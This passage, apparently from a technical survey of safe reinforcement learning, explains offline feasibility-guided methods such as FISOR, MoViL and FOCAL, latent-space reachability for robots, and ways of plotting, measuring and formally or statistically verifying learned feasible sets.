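Inside the learned set, FISOR looks for reward among the actions that stay in the set. Outside it, where a violation is unavoidable, the aim is to make the worst violation as small as possible. Both aims use *advantages*, which compare an action with the value of its state: $A_r=Q_r-V_r$ for reward and $A_h=Q_h-V_h$ for violation. If $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ is the probability of an action in the recorded behaviour, the policy is

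$$\pi(a|s)\propto\pi_\beta(a|s)\,w(s,a),$$

$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}e^{\alpha_1A_r(s,a)}\,\mathbf 1(Q_h(s,a)\le 0)&\text{if }V_h(s)\le 0,\\ e^{-\alpha_2A_h(s,a)}&\text{if }V_h(s)>0.\end{cases}$$

Zheng and colleagues used $\alpha_1=3$ and $\alpha_2=5$. At a feasible state, raising an action's reward advantage by 0.5 multiplies its weight by about 4.5, but an action that leaves the feasible set has weight zero regardless of its reward. An action that never occurs in the data has $\pi_\beta=0$, so its probability stays zero whatever its weight.

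FISOR trains this policy to imitate the recorded actions, multiplying each action's loss by $w$. The policy is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until an action remains. If some drivers in the data passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a diffusion model can represent both choices, whereas a policy that outputs a single average would steer into the obstacle. At run time, the model generates 16 actions and the robot takes the one with the lowest $Q_h$.

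The safety critic, the reward critic and the policy are trained separately. In the earlier method of Yu and colleagues, the critics and the policy depend on one another throughout training, so errors in one can spread to the others. When Zheng and colleagues adapted that method to recorded data, it exceeded the cost limit on most navigation tasks.

### FISOR on the benchmark

The 2024 tests covered 26 tasks from DSRL, a collection of recorded data for simulated robots and cars. A method passed a task if its *normalised cost*, the average total cost of an episode divided by a limit, was at most 1. The limit was 10 in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 in the others. FISOR passed all 26 tasks. None of the six alternatives did, including methods with explicit cost budgets and one other diffusion-based method. Plain imitation of the data had average normalised costs of 6.05, 10.58 and 3.21 in the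 three groups of tasks, compared with 0.35, 0.10 and 0.25 for FISOR.

A method can pass the benchmark and still violate constraints, because the benchmark allows a cost budget. FISOR was designed for zero violations, but its normalised cost was 0.00 on only seven tasks. On one task, in which a car pushes a box, it reached 0.89, or nearly nine units of cost per episode. Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to limited data. Training can restrict the policy's actions only at recorded states, and the policy may reach other states when it runs.

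They also removed or replaced parts of the method. Without the training objective for infeasible states, the policy was not trained to act outside the feasible set, and it failed five of six navigation tasks, with normalised costs of up to 6.53. Replacing the diffusion model with a single bell-shaped distribution also led to five failures. A third variant used the cost value function to identify the feasible set. It classified much of the feasible region as infeasible, and the reward fell in all eight tasks tested.

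### Inventing the missing violations

FISOR relies on violations in its training data. Xue and colleagues removed every unsafe transition from the records of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and trained FISOR on the rest. It failed all 17, with an average normalised cost of 10.70. Plain imitation also failed all 17, but its cost was lower, at 4.44. Because FISOR had no violations to learn from, its reward term pushed the policy away from the recorded behaviour and into unsafe states.

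Their remedy, PROCO, generates artificial violations in three steps. First, a large language model turns a description of the task and its constraint into a cost function, written as code. Xue and colleagues instruct the model to make the function strict, so that it also flags states close to a violation. They kept 100 real unsafe examples for an automatic check, in which the function must flag all of these examples and a reasonable share of the safe data. If it fails, the language model tries again with feedback.

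Next, PROCO trains several networks to predict the next state from the recorded transitions. Starting from recorded states, it simulates short futures with some random variation in the actions and keeps those that reach a flagged state. Finally, the safety critic trains on real and simulated transitions together. For the simulated ones it uses the worst prediction in the group of models $\hat T$:

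$$y=(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}V_h(s')\Big\}.$$

The strict cost function reduces the number of steps that the models must predict correctly. Starting 5.2 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the simulated car takes nine steps to violate the constraint under full braking. If the cost function flags every distance below 2 m, the car reaches a flagged state after four steps. But this cost function also rules out stopping safely 1 m from the wall.

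With PROCO, FISOR passed 15 of the 17 tasks and its average normalised cost fell to 0.60. Its normalised reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14, below the 0.36 of plain imitation. Two other offline methods improved, one from two passes to eight and the other from one to twelve. On the navigation tasks, whose dynamics are harder to learn, simulating further ahead made the policy less safe, which is consistent with model errors accumulating. Xue and colleagues prove that the critic detects every infeasible state if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 and the true dynamics are always among the models' predictions, but they concede that real models rarely meet this last condition.

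### Learning the set one horizon at a time

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents MoViL, which applies the trimming procedure from the first section to recorded transitions, without discounting. In round $k$, a transition is labelled 1 if it caused no violation and its next state survived round $k-1$, and 0 otherwise. A classifier learns the probability of label 1 at each state, and the state survives if this probability is at least 0.1. Unlike discounted values, the labels don't shrink towards zero as the violation gets more distant.

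In MoViL, deleting a feasible state by mistake is worse than keeping an infeasible one for another round, because the deleted state cannot return and its absence may cause the method to delete the states that lead to it. In round $k$, MoViL therefore keeps any recorded state that is followed by at least $k$ safe steps in the data.

Wang and Zhang prove a guarantee for deterministic dynamics. Suppose the recorded behaviour stays within a set of states with probability at least $\alpha$ at each step. If the classifier overestimates probabilities by less than 0.1 and underestimates them by no more than $\alpha-0.1$, the learned set contains all these states, and repeated rounds remove every infeasible state. The learned set may still be smaller than the largest feasible set, because the method may remove a state whose only safe action makes up 5% of the record.

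One experiment compared MoViL with FISOR on a car that moves at constant speed and steers around a disc, using 200,000 recorded transitions and a grid solution as the reference. MoViL rejected 0.62% of the feasible states and FISOR 5.52%, but MoViL also accepted 0.42% of the infeasible states, while FISOR accepted none. MoViL's set is therefore more accurate overall, but FISOR's errors are all conservative. Discounting alone would lead FISOR to accept infeasible states, so its caution here probably comes from the expectile, which lies above the true minimum. Discounting also has little effect in this task because a car that can't avoid the disc crashes within a few dozen steps.

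MoViL passed all 17 DSRL tasks, with average normalised costs of 0.04 and 0.03 in the two groups. GSCO, which limits how far the policy departs from the data, also passed them all, but with slightly higher costs and mostly lower rewards. FISOR failed one task. Much of MoViL's reward comes from its task policy, which imitates only the best-rewarded fifth of the low-cost trajectories. On eight of the tasks, this policy alone earned more reward than the full method but had a cost close to the limit; adding the learned set reduced the cost.

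These costs are not directly comparable with the 2024 figures, because Wang and Zhang used a limit of 10 for every task. Even after conversion, the results for FISOR differ between the two papers. On the driving task with easy roads and dense traffic, its total cost per episode was about 1.3 in the 2024 tests and 12.6 in the new ones. A small lead on a single task is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

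### Following the critic's slope

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, keep FISOR's safety critic and change how the policy uses it. Exponential weights magnify errors. With $\alpha_1=3$, overestimating an advantage by 1 multiplies the action's weight by about 20, so a few misjudged transitions can dominate training. Their method, FOCAL, instead moves the policy's action $\hat a$ along the slope of a critic while keeping it near the recorded action $a$. The main terms of its loss are

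$$\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_rQ_r(s,\hat a)\ \text{ inside the set},\qquad \|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_hQ_h(s,\hat a)\ \text{ outside it}.$$

FOCAL replaces the diffusion model with a network that turns a state and a short random code into an action in one pass. The spread of the code is $-V_h(s)$, limited to between 0.1 and 1. The network therefore produces varied actions where $V_h(s)$ is close to −1, and only typical ones near the edge of the set, where it is close to 0. Since $h$ is either −1 or 25, the exact reachability value can only be one of these two numbers. Values between −1 and 0 come from discounting, the expectile or the network's smoothing, so the spread reflects how conservative the critic's estimate is, not the physical distance to the edge.

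FOCAL passed all 26 of its test tasks, two of which differ from the 2024 tasks. The table gives average normalised rewards and costs, with the same limits as in 2024.

| Task group | FISOR reward | FISOR cost | FOCAL reward | FOCAL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, 9 tasks | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

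In the first two groups, FOCAL earned more reward at a similar cost. In the MetaDrive driving tasks, it earned no more reward, and its cost came much closer to the limit. FOCAL is also faster. On one walking task, it took 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps, while FISOR took about 18.

### From camera images to a latent state

All these methods start from a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. A robot lifting an open bag of sweets has no such list for the sweets, and it is hard to write a formula for "about to spill". In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) compute the feasible set inside a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what the robot's cameras will show.

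The world model consists of an encoder and a transition model. The encoder compresses each new observation, together with the model's prediction from the previous step, into a *latent state* $z$. The prediction matters because a single image does not show how fast the bag is moving. The transition model predicts the next latent state from $z$ and an action. For a simulated car seen from above, $z$ had 544 numbers, far too many for a grid.

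Failure becomes a matter of labelling pictures. People or a simulator mark each recorded image as safe or failed, and a small classifier $h_\mu(z)$ learns the difference by minimising

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{safe}}\max\{0,\delta+h_\mu(z)\}+\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{failed}}\max\{0,\delta-h_\mu(z)\}.$$

The loss is zero once every safe image scores at most $-\delta$ and every failed image at least $\delta$. (The paper uses the opposite signs.) The classifier then takes the place of $h$ in Fisac's rule, and the world model supplies the next state $z'$:

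$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)h_\mu(z)+\gamma\max\Big\{h_\mu(z),\ \min_a\mathbb{E}\,[V(z')]\Big\}.$$

The critic can now learn about any action, including dangerous ones, from imagined trajectories, without moving the robot. For the car, each imagined trajectory starts from a recorded observation and lasts only 25 steps, because longer ones drift away from the model's training data.

The car problem has an exact solution to compare with. Trained on 2,000 trajectories of random steering, the image-based critic wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as feasible and 2.1% as infeasible. For a critic given the true position, the figures were 1.1% and 0.8%. From 250 feasible starting states, the image-based policy avoided the obstacle in 240 cases and the position-based policy in 246, so using images reduced performance only slightly in this small problem.

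In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them, though it could touch and tilt them. In one recorded failure, the reachability value turned positive at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, a filter based on the reachability value reduced the failure rate from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. A filter trained to estimate the discounted risk of failure had a failure rate of 28% at one threshold and 22% at a stricter one, but at the stricter threshold it left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

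For the real bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories, 150 of them with spills, and labelled the images by hand. They applied the filter to a policy that had learned from unsafe demonstrations with a sealed bag. Runs with a spill fell by 63.6%, from 11 to 4 out of 15. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy.

### Constraints in words and unfamiliar bodies

Each of these filters enforces one constraint and must be retrained to enforce a different one. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single critic that also receives an instruction such as "avoid the milk box". A pretrained robot model converts the images, the text and the arm's position into one list of numbers. The critic learns from simulator runs rather than imagined ones.

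In a block-moving task with obstacles, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of runs, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. With a separate filter for each object, collisions occurred in 56% of runs, but more runs succeeded. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped fell from 62% to 6%.

The critic did respond to the wording of the instruction. In another test of the block task, a controller steered the arm straight at one of two objects. The arm hit the object named in the instruction in 26% of runs and touched the unnamed one in 74%. With objects absent from the filter's training, it hit the named object twice as often, in 52% of runs.

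The labels still came from $h$, which was computed from distances in the simulator rather than from language. Tabbara and colleagues tested how well eleven vision-language models detected failures in 500 images, half of which showed one. The most accurate model detected only 56.4% of the failures. Several others classified almost every image as safe, which is the wrong bias for a safety label because it leaves failures undetected.

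*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses one filter for robots with different bodies. The same hand movement can swing one robot's elbow into an obstacle but not another's. The filter therefore represents a robot as a sequence of links, each with its position, speed and relation to the scene, and combines the links' danger scores. The simulated tests used five two-armed robots, leaving each in turn out of the filter's training, and placed an obstacle in the path of a planner that ignored it.

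On average, collisions fell from 64.1% of runs to 39.8% on robots in the training set and to 49.8% on the robot left out. But on the Piper, a filter trained on the other four robots raised collisions from 51.6% to 56.0%. The discount factor of 0.9 may be part of the cause. With that factor, on the chain of states with $h=\pm1$, Fisac's rule would miss violations seven or more steps away, and seven steps is 0.28 seconds at this robot's 25 steps per second.

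### Feasible only in the model

Nakamura and colleagues state that even an exact solution would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. They tested this by training the car's world model on data without right turns. The critic then rejected states from which the car could escape only by turning right. This error is conservative, because removing an action can raise the minimum over actions but never lower it.

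Wrong predictions can instead be dangerous. Suppose a model learns the braking car's dynamics on a dry road, and the car then drives on the wet road from the first section, which halves its braking. At 10 m/s, every state between 5.5 m and 10.5 m is then false-safe, and would still appear feasible however many trajectories were imagined with the model.

The methods above reduce this risk mainly by staying close to their data. FISOR and FOCAL imitate recorded actions, MoViL drops states with too few safe actions, and Nakamura and colleagues restart imagined trajectories from real observations. PROCO also plans for the worst of its models' predictions. These precautions affect training and the choice of actions, but they do not alert a running robot to an unfamiliar state. Not every unfamiliar image is dangerous, however. The filter for the bag of sweets also worked with other bag colours and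 backgrounds.

An alarm could use the disagreement $u(z)$ between several world models. With a tolerance $u_0$, replacing $h(z)$ by $\max\{h(z),u(z)-u_0\}$ would make leaving the data count as a violation, and the critic would learn to avoid states from which this is inevitable. But models trained on the same dry road would make similar predictions on the wet one, so the car could detect the error only by comparing predictions with results. If it first brakes 5.5 m from the wall, the models predict a speed of 9 m/s after one step, but the speedometer shows 9.5. The car is then 4.5 m from the wall and needs 9.5 m to stop.

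## Plotting a learned set and measuring its errors

For a system with two state variables, researchers plot the learned feasible set to see its boundary, which they can't read from the network's weights. They evaluate the network at every point of a grid, and plotting software draws the *zero contour*, the curve along which the value is zero. The software interpolates between neighbouring grid points whose values have opposite signs to place the curve. If the exact boundary is available, researchers plot it on the same axes.

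### A plot with a known answer

Yu and colleagues tested their method on the *double integrator*, an object that moves along a line while a controller chooses its acceleration. The state consists of the position $x_1$ and the speed $x_2$, which must both stay within ±5. The acceleration lies within ±0.5. The constraint function is

$$h(s)=\max\{|x_1|,|x_2|\}-5.$$

An object moving to the right needs a distance of $x_2^2/(2\cdot 0.5)=x_2^2$ to stop, and it has $5-x_1$ left. For positive speeds, the exact boundary is therefore

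$$x_2=\sqrt{5-x_1}.$$

At $x_1=1$ the highest feasible speed is 2, and at the left edge it is about 3.16. For objects moving to the left, the boundary is the same curve rotated 180 degrees, $x_2=-\sqrt{5+x_1}$. The two curves enclose an area of 42.2 in a square of area 100, so a violation is unavoidable from 58% of the states that satisfy the constraint.

A coarse grid can place the contour well. At $x_1=1$ and speeds near 2, the exact value is $x_2^2-4$, which is −0.39 at a speed of 1.9 and +0.41 at 2.1. A straight line between these two values crosses zero at 1.9975. The greater risk with a coarse grid is that a small false-safe patch between grid points will be missing from the plot.

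Yu and colleagues plotted their learned set over a numerical solution of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation and found that the two matched. Their network estimates the feasible set of the policy they trained, so the match also means that this policy keeps the object safe from nearly every state where any policy could. A planner with a barrier constraint had a visibly smaller set. They compared the sets visually and did not count misclassified states. On a plot 10 cm wide, a line half a millimetre thick covers 0.05 units and hides smaller errors.

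Adding sample trajectories to such a plot can reveal false-safe states without the exact boundary. In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues marked each starting state of the braking car with a solid dot, later states with hollow dots, and a violation with a cross. If a trajectory starts inside a policy's learned set and ends in a cross, its starting state is false-safe. Yang and colleagues also repeated the plots during training. After 10 iterations, fast cars still crashed from states inside the largest feasible set. By iteration 10,000, the policy's feasible set had grown almost to the exact boundary.

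Plotting the value along a trajectory is also useful, because the exact reachability value never rises along a trajectory under a fixed policy. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tracked the value for a simulated robot dog that collided with an obstacle. A network trained by an earlier method gave the starting state a negative value, but the value rose and turned positive as the robot approached the obstacle. Discounting alone can cause such a rise because it hides distant violations, but the starting state is false-safe whatever the cause.

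### Slices through larger systems

When the state has more than two variables, a flat plot can show only a *slice*, where two variables vary and the rest are fixed. Yu and colleagues drew slices for a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. It follows a circle, but its altitude $z$ must stay between 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Six of the twelve state variables describe the quadrotor's motion, and the other six describe the next waypoint on the circle.

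They varied the horizontal position and altitude, with separate plots for vertical speeds of −1, 0 and 1 m/s. They set the horizontal speed, pitch and pitch rate to zero and used the waypoint nearest to each position. For each point, the trained policy supplied an action, and the safety critic gave the value of that state and action.

The learned set was smaller than the constraint set because it left out states in which the quadrotor was near a limit and flying towards it. A correct feasible set must also leave out some of these states, because a level quadrotor cannot push itself downwards and only gravity can stop its climb. A quadrotor climbing at 1 m/s rises another $1/(2\cdot 9.8)$ m, or about 5 cm, before it stops, so altitudes above about 1.45 m are infeasible at this speed.

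Yu and colleagues made the same plots for policies trained with a barrier function and with a safety index. At vertical speeds of −1 and 1 m/s, both functions rejected every altitude between the limits. Yu and colleagues attribute this to hand-made functions being conservative, but the barrier's formula, $\dot h+0.1h$, accepts some of these states. In the lower half of the permitted range, a climbing quadrotor is moving away from the nearer limit, so $\dot h=-1$ and the barrier's value is about −1, which the formula accepts. The plotted values came from a trained network, so approximation error may explain part of the rejected area.

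Slices can also give a wrong impression of a set's size. For the double integrator, each slice is a line of constant speed. Every position within the limits is feasible at speed 0, 60% are feasible at speed 2, and none are at speed 4. Someone who saw only the slice at speed 0 would conclude that the whole constraint set is feasible, although only 42% of it is. Setting all the remaining speeds to zero, a natural choice for a slice, tends to select the safest states.

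The fixed coordinate values may also never occur together when the system runs. The quadrotor's circular path has a radius of 1 m and its centre at an altitude of 1 m, so it crosses the upper limit at 60 degrees to the horizontal. A quadrotor that follows this path and climbs at 1 m/s there also moves sideways at 0.58 m/s, but the slice fixes the sideways speed at zero and so excludes this state. A correct value in the slice therefore does not show that the values are correct at the states the quadrotor visits, and a wrong value in the slice may do no harm.

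Yu and colleagues started their training runs from random combinations of speed, pitch and pitch rate, with vertical speeds of up to 1.5 m/s, so their network had training data near the slices. A network trained only on the states that a good policy visits would have to extrapolate over most of a slice, and the plot would look just as smooth.

### Running the policy from every grid point

A contour plot shows what a function predicts, but the policy may behave differently. A *rollout map* tests the policy directly. For every grid point, researchers start the simulator in that state, run the policy, and colour the point by whether the run violates the constraint. Yang and colleagues made the feasible-set maps in their tutorial this way.

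In one braking experiment, the constraint used the formula for the reachability value under full braking. The formula did not depend on training, so its zero contour was almost exact from the beginning. But after ten iterations the policy had not yet learned to brake properly, and its feasible set was much smaller. A contour plot of the formula would have looked the same at iteration 10 and iteration 10,000, whereas the rollout maps showed the policy improving.

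A violation on a rollout map shows that the tested policy fails from that state, but another policy might succeed. The map can therefore test a network's estimate for the same policy, but it can't show that a state lies outside the largest feasible set. A run without a violation is stronger evidence, because in a deterministic simulator it proves that the state is safe for the length of the run, though a violation could still occur later.

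A grid with 100 points along each axis needs 10,000 runs for two state variables and $10^{12}$ for six, so researchers map only a slice of starting states for larger systems. Yang and colleagues did this for the unicycle that steers around a disc, fixing the starting speed at 1 m/s and using a single starting heading. The unicycle leaves the slice as soon as it turns or changes speed, so each run still tests the policy in all four state variables. However, the map does not cover other starting speeds or headings.

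### Three measures and their blind spots

When correct labels are available, from an exact solution or from runs of the policy, researchers can count the errors. Three measures are common:

- The *false-safe rate* is the share of infeasible states that the network accepts as feasible.
- The *share recovered* is the share of feasible states that it accepts.
- The *volume* is the share of all states that it accepts, whether correctly or not.

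The double integrator shows why none of the three is enough alone. The table gives all three for several hypothetical networks, calculated over the square where position and velocity are both within ±5.

| Learned set | False-safe rate | Share recovered | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 100% | 42.2% |
| Every value 0.1 too low | 1.0% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Every value 0.1 too high | 0% | 97.0% | 40.9% |
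| Speed entered with the wrong sign | 21.4% | 70.7% | 42.2% |
| Every state accepted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No state accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A network can recover the whole feasible set by accepting every state, or get a perfect false-safe rate by accepting none. Measuring volume can't reveal a wrong sign, because the accepted region is still the right size even though its shape is wrong.

Published error rates also use different denominators. In the second row of the table, the false-safe states cover an area of 0.59, which is 0.6% of all states, 1.0% of the infeasible states and 1.4% of the accepted states. Chen and colleagues divided by the infeasible states in their humanoid tests, while Nakamura and colleagues divided by all states in their car test, so their figures are not directly comparable. For a user who runs the system only from accepted states, the relevant figure is the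 percentage of accepted states that are false-safe.

Volume is hard to interpret in systems with many variables. A set that is 3% too short in each of nine directions has $0.97^9$, or 76%, of the correct volume, although its boundary is close to the right place everywhere. A thin false-safe layer around the boundary also takes up a larger share of the volume as the number of variables grows.

### What a sample of runs can guarantee

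Large systems have no exact boundary to compare with, but random sampling can still limit how wrong a learned set is. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw $N$ random states from the learned set and run the policy from each one. They count the $k$ runs that violate the constraint, which they call outliers. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns errors on held-out data into guarantees for new data, then gives

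$$\text{expected safety}\ \ge\ \frac{N-k}{N+1}.$$

With $N=1000$ and $k=0$, this is $1000/1001$, or about 99.90%. A single violation lowers it to $999/1001$, or 99.80%.

This holds only on average. If a share $p$ of the accepted states is false-safe, the sample contains $Np$ violations on average, and the formula gives an average of $N(1-p)/(N+1)$, slightly below the true safe share of $1-p$. A sample with unusually few violations can still give too high a figure. For example, if a network for the double integrator puts every value 0.01 too low, 0.147% of the accepted states are false-safe. A test of 1,000 accepted states has a 23% chance of missing them all, in which case the formula gives 99.90%, although the true safe share is 99.85%.

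The formula also doesn't guarantee that any particular state is safe. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed policy, a given state either always leads to a violation or never does, so an expected safety of 99.9% means that up to about one accepted state in a thousand may lead to a violation every time the system starts there. In the double-integrator example, the false-safe states all lie in a thin strip along the boundary. Random samples seldom fall in this strip, but a controller that earns more reward by moving fast towards a limit could enter it on every run.

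To guard against lucky samples, Lin and Bansal give a second version with a chosen confidence level. With probability at least $1-\beta$ over the random sample, the false-safe share of the accepted states is at most $\epsilon$ if

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,(1-\epsilon)^{N-j}\,\epsilon^{j}\le\beta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer violations when the true share is $\epsilon$. For $k=0$ it reduces to $(1-\epsilon)^N$. If none of 1,000 sampled states is a violation, at least 99.70% of the sampled region is safe, with 95% confidence. With $\beta=10^{-16}$, the value Lin and Bansal use to make the chance of a misleading sample negligible, the bound falls to 96.4%.

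Lin and Bansal obtain the same inequality from *scenario optimisation*, which solves a problem using a random sample of its constraints and bounds the probability that the solution violates a new one. They also prove that conformal prediction in general reduces to a scenario problem. The inequality is also the standard exact bound on an unknown proportion, so this guarantee can be derived by counting.

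The number of runs required does not grow with the number of state variables. At $\beta=10^{-16}$, guaranteeing 99.99% safety takes about 368,000 runs without a violation. Lin and Bansal used about 3.7 million runs to apply the method to a DeepReach solution for three vehicles that must avoid one another, a problem with nine state variables.

Requiring a value below some negative threshold, instead of below zero, can make the accepted set smaller and safer. The largest set with no violations in the sample filled 56% of the state space and had a guarantee of 99.999%. Accepting a few violations raised the volume to 81% but lowered the guarantee to 99.974%, which permits 26 times as many false-safe states per accepted state.

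Sampling can also improve the set. Lin and Bansal retrained the network to predict the worst value measured in each run, and gave cautious errors a thousandth of the weight of dangerous ones. For the three vehicles, this raised the volume with a 99.99% guarantee only from 78.2% to 80%. For a rocket with six state variables that must land without entering forbidden zones, the original network was so inaccurate that no threshold gave a usable set, and retraining raised the volume from zero to 19%.

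These guarantees cover a fixed time horizon and simulated runs without disturbances. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Random sampling would not cover them, since the worst gust of wind may almost never be sampled.

### Checking every state

However large a sample is, it can't rule out that a false-safe state remains. *Formal verification* uses a mathematical proof instead, and so covers every state in the chosen range. The 2024 paper by Yang, Hu and colleagues checks two conditions for a learned value $V_\theta$ and a fixed policy, where $s'$ is the next state under that policy:

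1. If $V_\theta(s)\le 0$, then $h(s)\le 0$.
2. If $V_\theta(s)\le 0$, then $V_\theta(s')\le 0$.

As with a barrier function, the two conditions together prove that the policy stays safe forever from every accepted state. They do not require $V_\theta$ to equal the reachability value, which a network could hardly match exactly.

The proof relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear, with one linear piece for each pattern of which units output zero and which pass their input on. A solver for *mixed-integer linear programs* represents each unit with a variable that is 0 or 1, then searches for a state that violates one of the conditions. It rules out large groups of patterns at once by calculating bounds on the output. If the search ends without a counterexample, that condition holds everywhere.

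Checking every pattern is difficult even for small networks. The second condition contains the value network twice and, for nonlinear systems, a network that models the dynamics. If each of these three has 64 units, there are up to $2^{192}$ patterns. Yang and colleagues therefore train the networks with a penalty on patterns that differ between neighbouring states, which leaves fewer patterns to check.

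A newly trained network usually fails the test, so the method searches for counterexamples, retrains the network on them, and calls the solver once the search finds no more. On a version of the double integrator, the first network's contour lay outside the exact boundary, and the system left the learned set in one step from many states near the set's edge. This network's training used a discount factor of 0.9, which enlarges the set even when training is perfect. After retraining, the contour lay slightly inside the exact boundary.

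The method succeeded on all nine test systems, which had two to six state variables. The table shows five of them. The share recovered is a fraction of the fixed policy's feasible set, which Yang and colleagues estimated with runs of 100 steps.

| System | State variables | Time for the final proof | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 0.5 s | 94.0% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 11.6 s | 91.1% |
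| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 171.5 s | 40.4% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 311.9 s | 87.2% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 5.5 s | 40.3% |

Proof time depends on more than the number of variables. The arm has linear dynamics, so its final proof took seconds, but the solver had to run 15 times before no counterexample remained. For both the cart and the arm, the verified set leaves out more than half of the feasible set, because retraining on counterexamples tends to shrink the accepted region.

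Failed proofs waste much of the certification time. A search that follows the network's gradient checks only states near its starting points, so it can miss violations elsewhere, and the slow solver then runs too early. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a collection of decision trees on random states labelled by whether they break a condition. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and new training examples come from the boxes where the trees consistently predict a violation. Across four of the earlier test systems and a small racing car, this shortened certification and generally gave larger certified sets.

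The proof applies to the model given to the solver. For nonlinear systems, Yang and colleagues verify a network fitted to the dynamics, not the original equations. Clement and colleagues explicitly assume that, inside the certified set, the fitted model matches the real system under the backup policy. Their physical car had no violations on a track that was new to it, which is encouraging but does not prove that the model matches the system at every state.

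### Bounding the error of the value

Another kind of proof suits networks trained on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, such as DeepReach. A small average residual certifies nothing, as an earlier section explained, but a limit on the residual at every state does. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use a solver that reasons about formulas containing sines and exponentials. It looks for any state where the error at the final time exceeds $\epsilon_1$, or any state and time where the residual exceeds $\epsilon_2$. If neither exists, then at time $t$

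$$|V_\theta(s,t)-V_h(s,t)|\le\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2(T-t).$$

If $\epsilon$ denotes the right-hand side of this bound, states with $V_\theta\le-\epsilon$ are certainly feasible up to time $T$ and those with $V_\theta>\epsilon$ are certainly infeasible. The proof leaves the states in between undecided. With $\epsilon_1=0.01$ and $\epsilon_2=0.05$, $\epsilon$ is 0.06 for a one-second horizon and 0.31 for a six-second one. For Yu and colleagues' double integrator at $x_1=1$, a network with nearly exact values would leave speeds between about 1.92 and 2.08 undecided over six seconds.

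Long horizons therefore need very small residuals. Solanki and colleagues train on both the average residual and the largest residual in each batch, and add training points around every counterexample. Their detailed example is a double integrator with a horizon of one second. The theorem also covers worst-case disturbances, but no algorithm can decide every formula of the kind the solver must check.

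### When the dynamics are unknown

The proofs above need a model, and Lin and Bansal's test needs a simulator. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) learn a model of the dynamics and use conformal prediction to allow for its errors. They compare the model's predictions with 1,000 recorded trajectories and choose a margin for each time step so that, with probability at least $1-\alpha=0.9$, a new trajectory stays within the margins at every step.

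For each of $N=2000$ new starting states, they predict $K$ steps and add the margins. A start passes if none of the resulting regions touches the failure set. If a share $q$ of the starts passes, the probability that a run stays safe for $K$ steps is at least

$$\Big(q-\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\Big)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

With $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 0.030, so even if every start passes, the guarantee is only $0.970\times 0.9\times 0.95$, or 83%. The theorem also assumes that the margins are reliable from each starting state, but conformal prediction normally ensures this only on average. Subtracting $\alpha$ instead of multiplying by $1-\alpha$ fixes this and changes the result very little when nearly all starts pass.

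Counting violations directly could give a stronger guarantee for the same policy. If none of the 1,000 recorded runs violated the constraint, Lin and Bansal's inequality would guarantee 99.7% safety with 95% confidence. The predicted regions also make it possible to check a new starting state before the system runs from it, and they provided a quantity for Ma and colleagues to improve in training. In a pole-balancing task, their policy had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, while none of the five methods they compared it with had one beyond 20.

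The approach follows individual trajectories instead of covering the state space, so it can handle far larger systems than formal proofs can. It produces one probability for a given distribution of starting states, not a boundary one could plot.

| Check | What it limits | Time covered | State variables in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting violations in random runs | False-safe share of the accepted states | Fixed horizon | 6 and 9 |
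| Mixed-integer proof | Any violation from an accepted state | Forever | 2 to 6 |
| Bound on the residual | Error of the value at every state | Fixed horizon | 2 |
| Conformal reachability | Probability of a violation from a random start | $K$ steps | Up to 72 |

These checks don't measure whether the policy does anything useful. In Ma and colleagues' drone tests, the 2023 method of Ganai and colleagues matched the new method's safety guarantees over long horizons. It did so because the drone had learned to stay nearly in place, and it earned almost no reward.

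## Maximising reward inside a feasible set that is still being learned

A feasible set is only useful if the policy also does its task there. Learning the set and the policy together is circular. The policy should pursue reward only in states where it can stay safe, but a critic that evaluates the current policy learns the feasible set of that policy, which changes with every policy update. For example, if a car has not yet learned to brake, its feasible set contains only states in which it is parked, so it has almost no safe states in which to practise driving.

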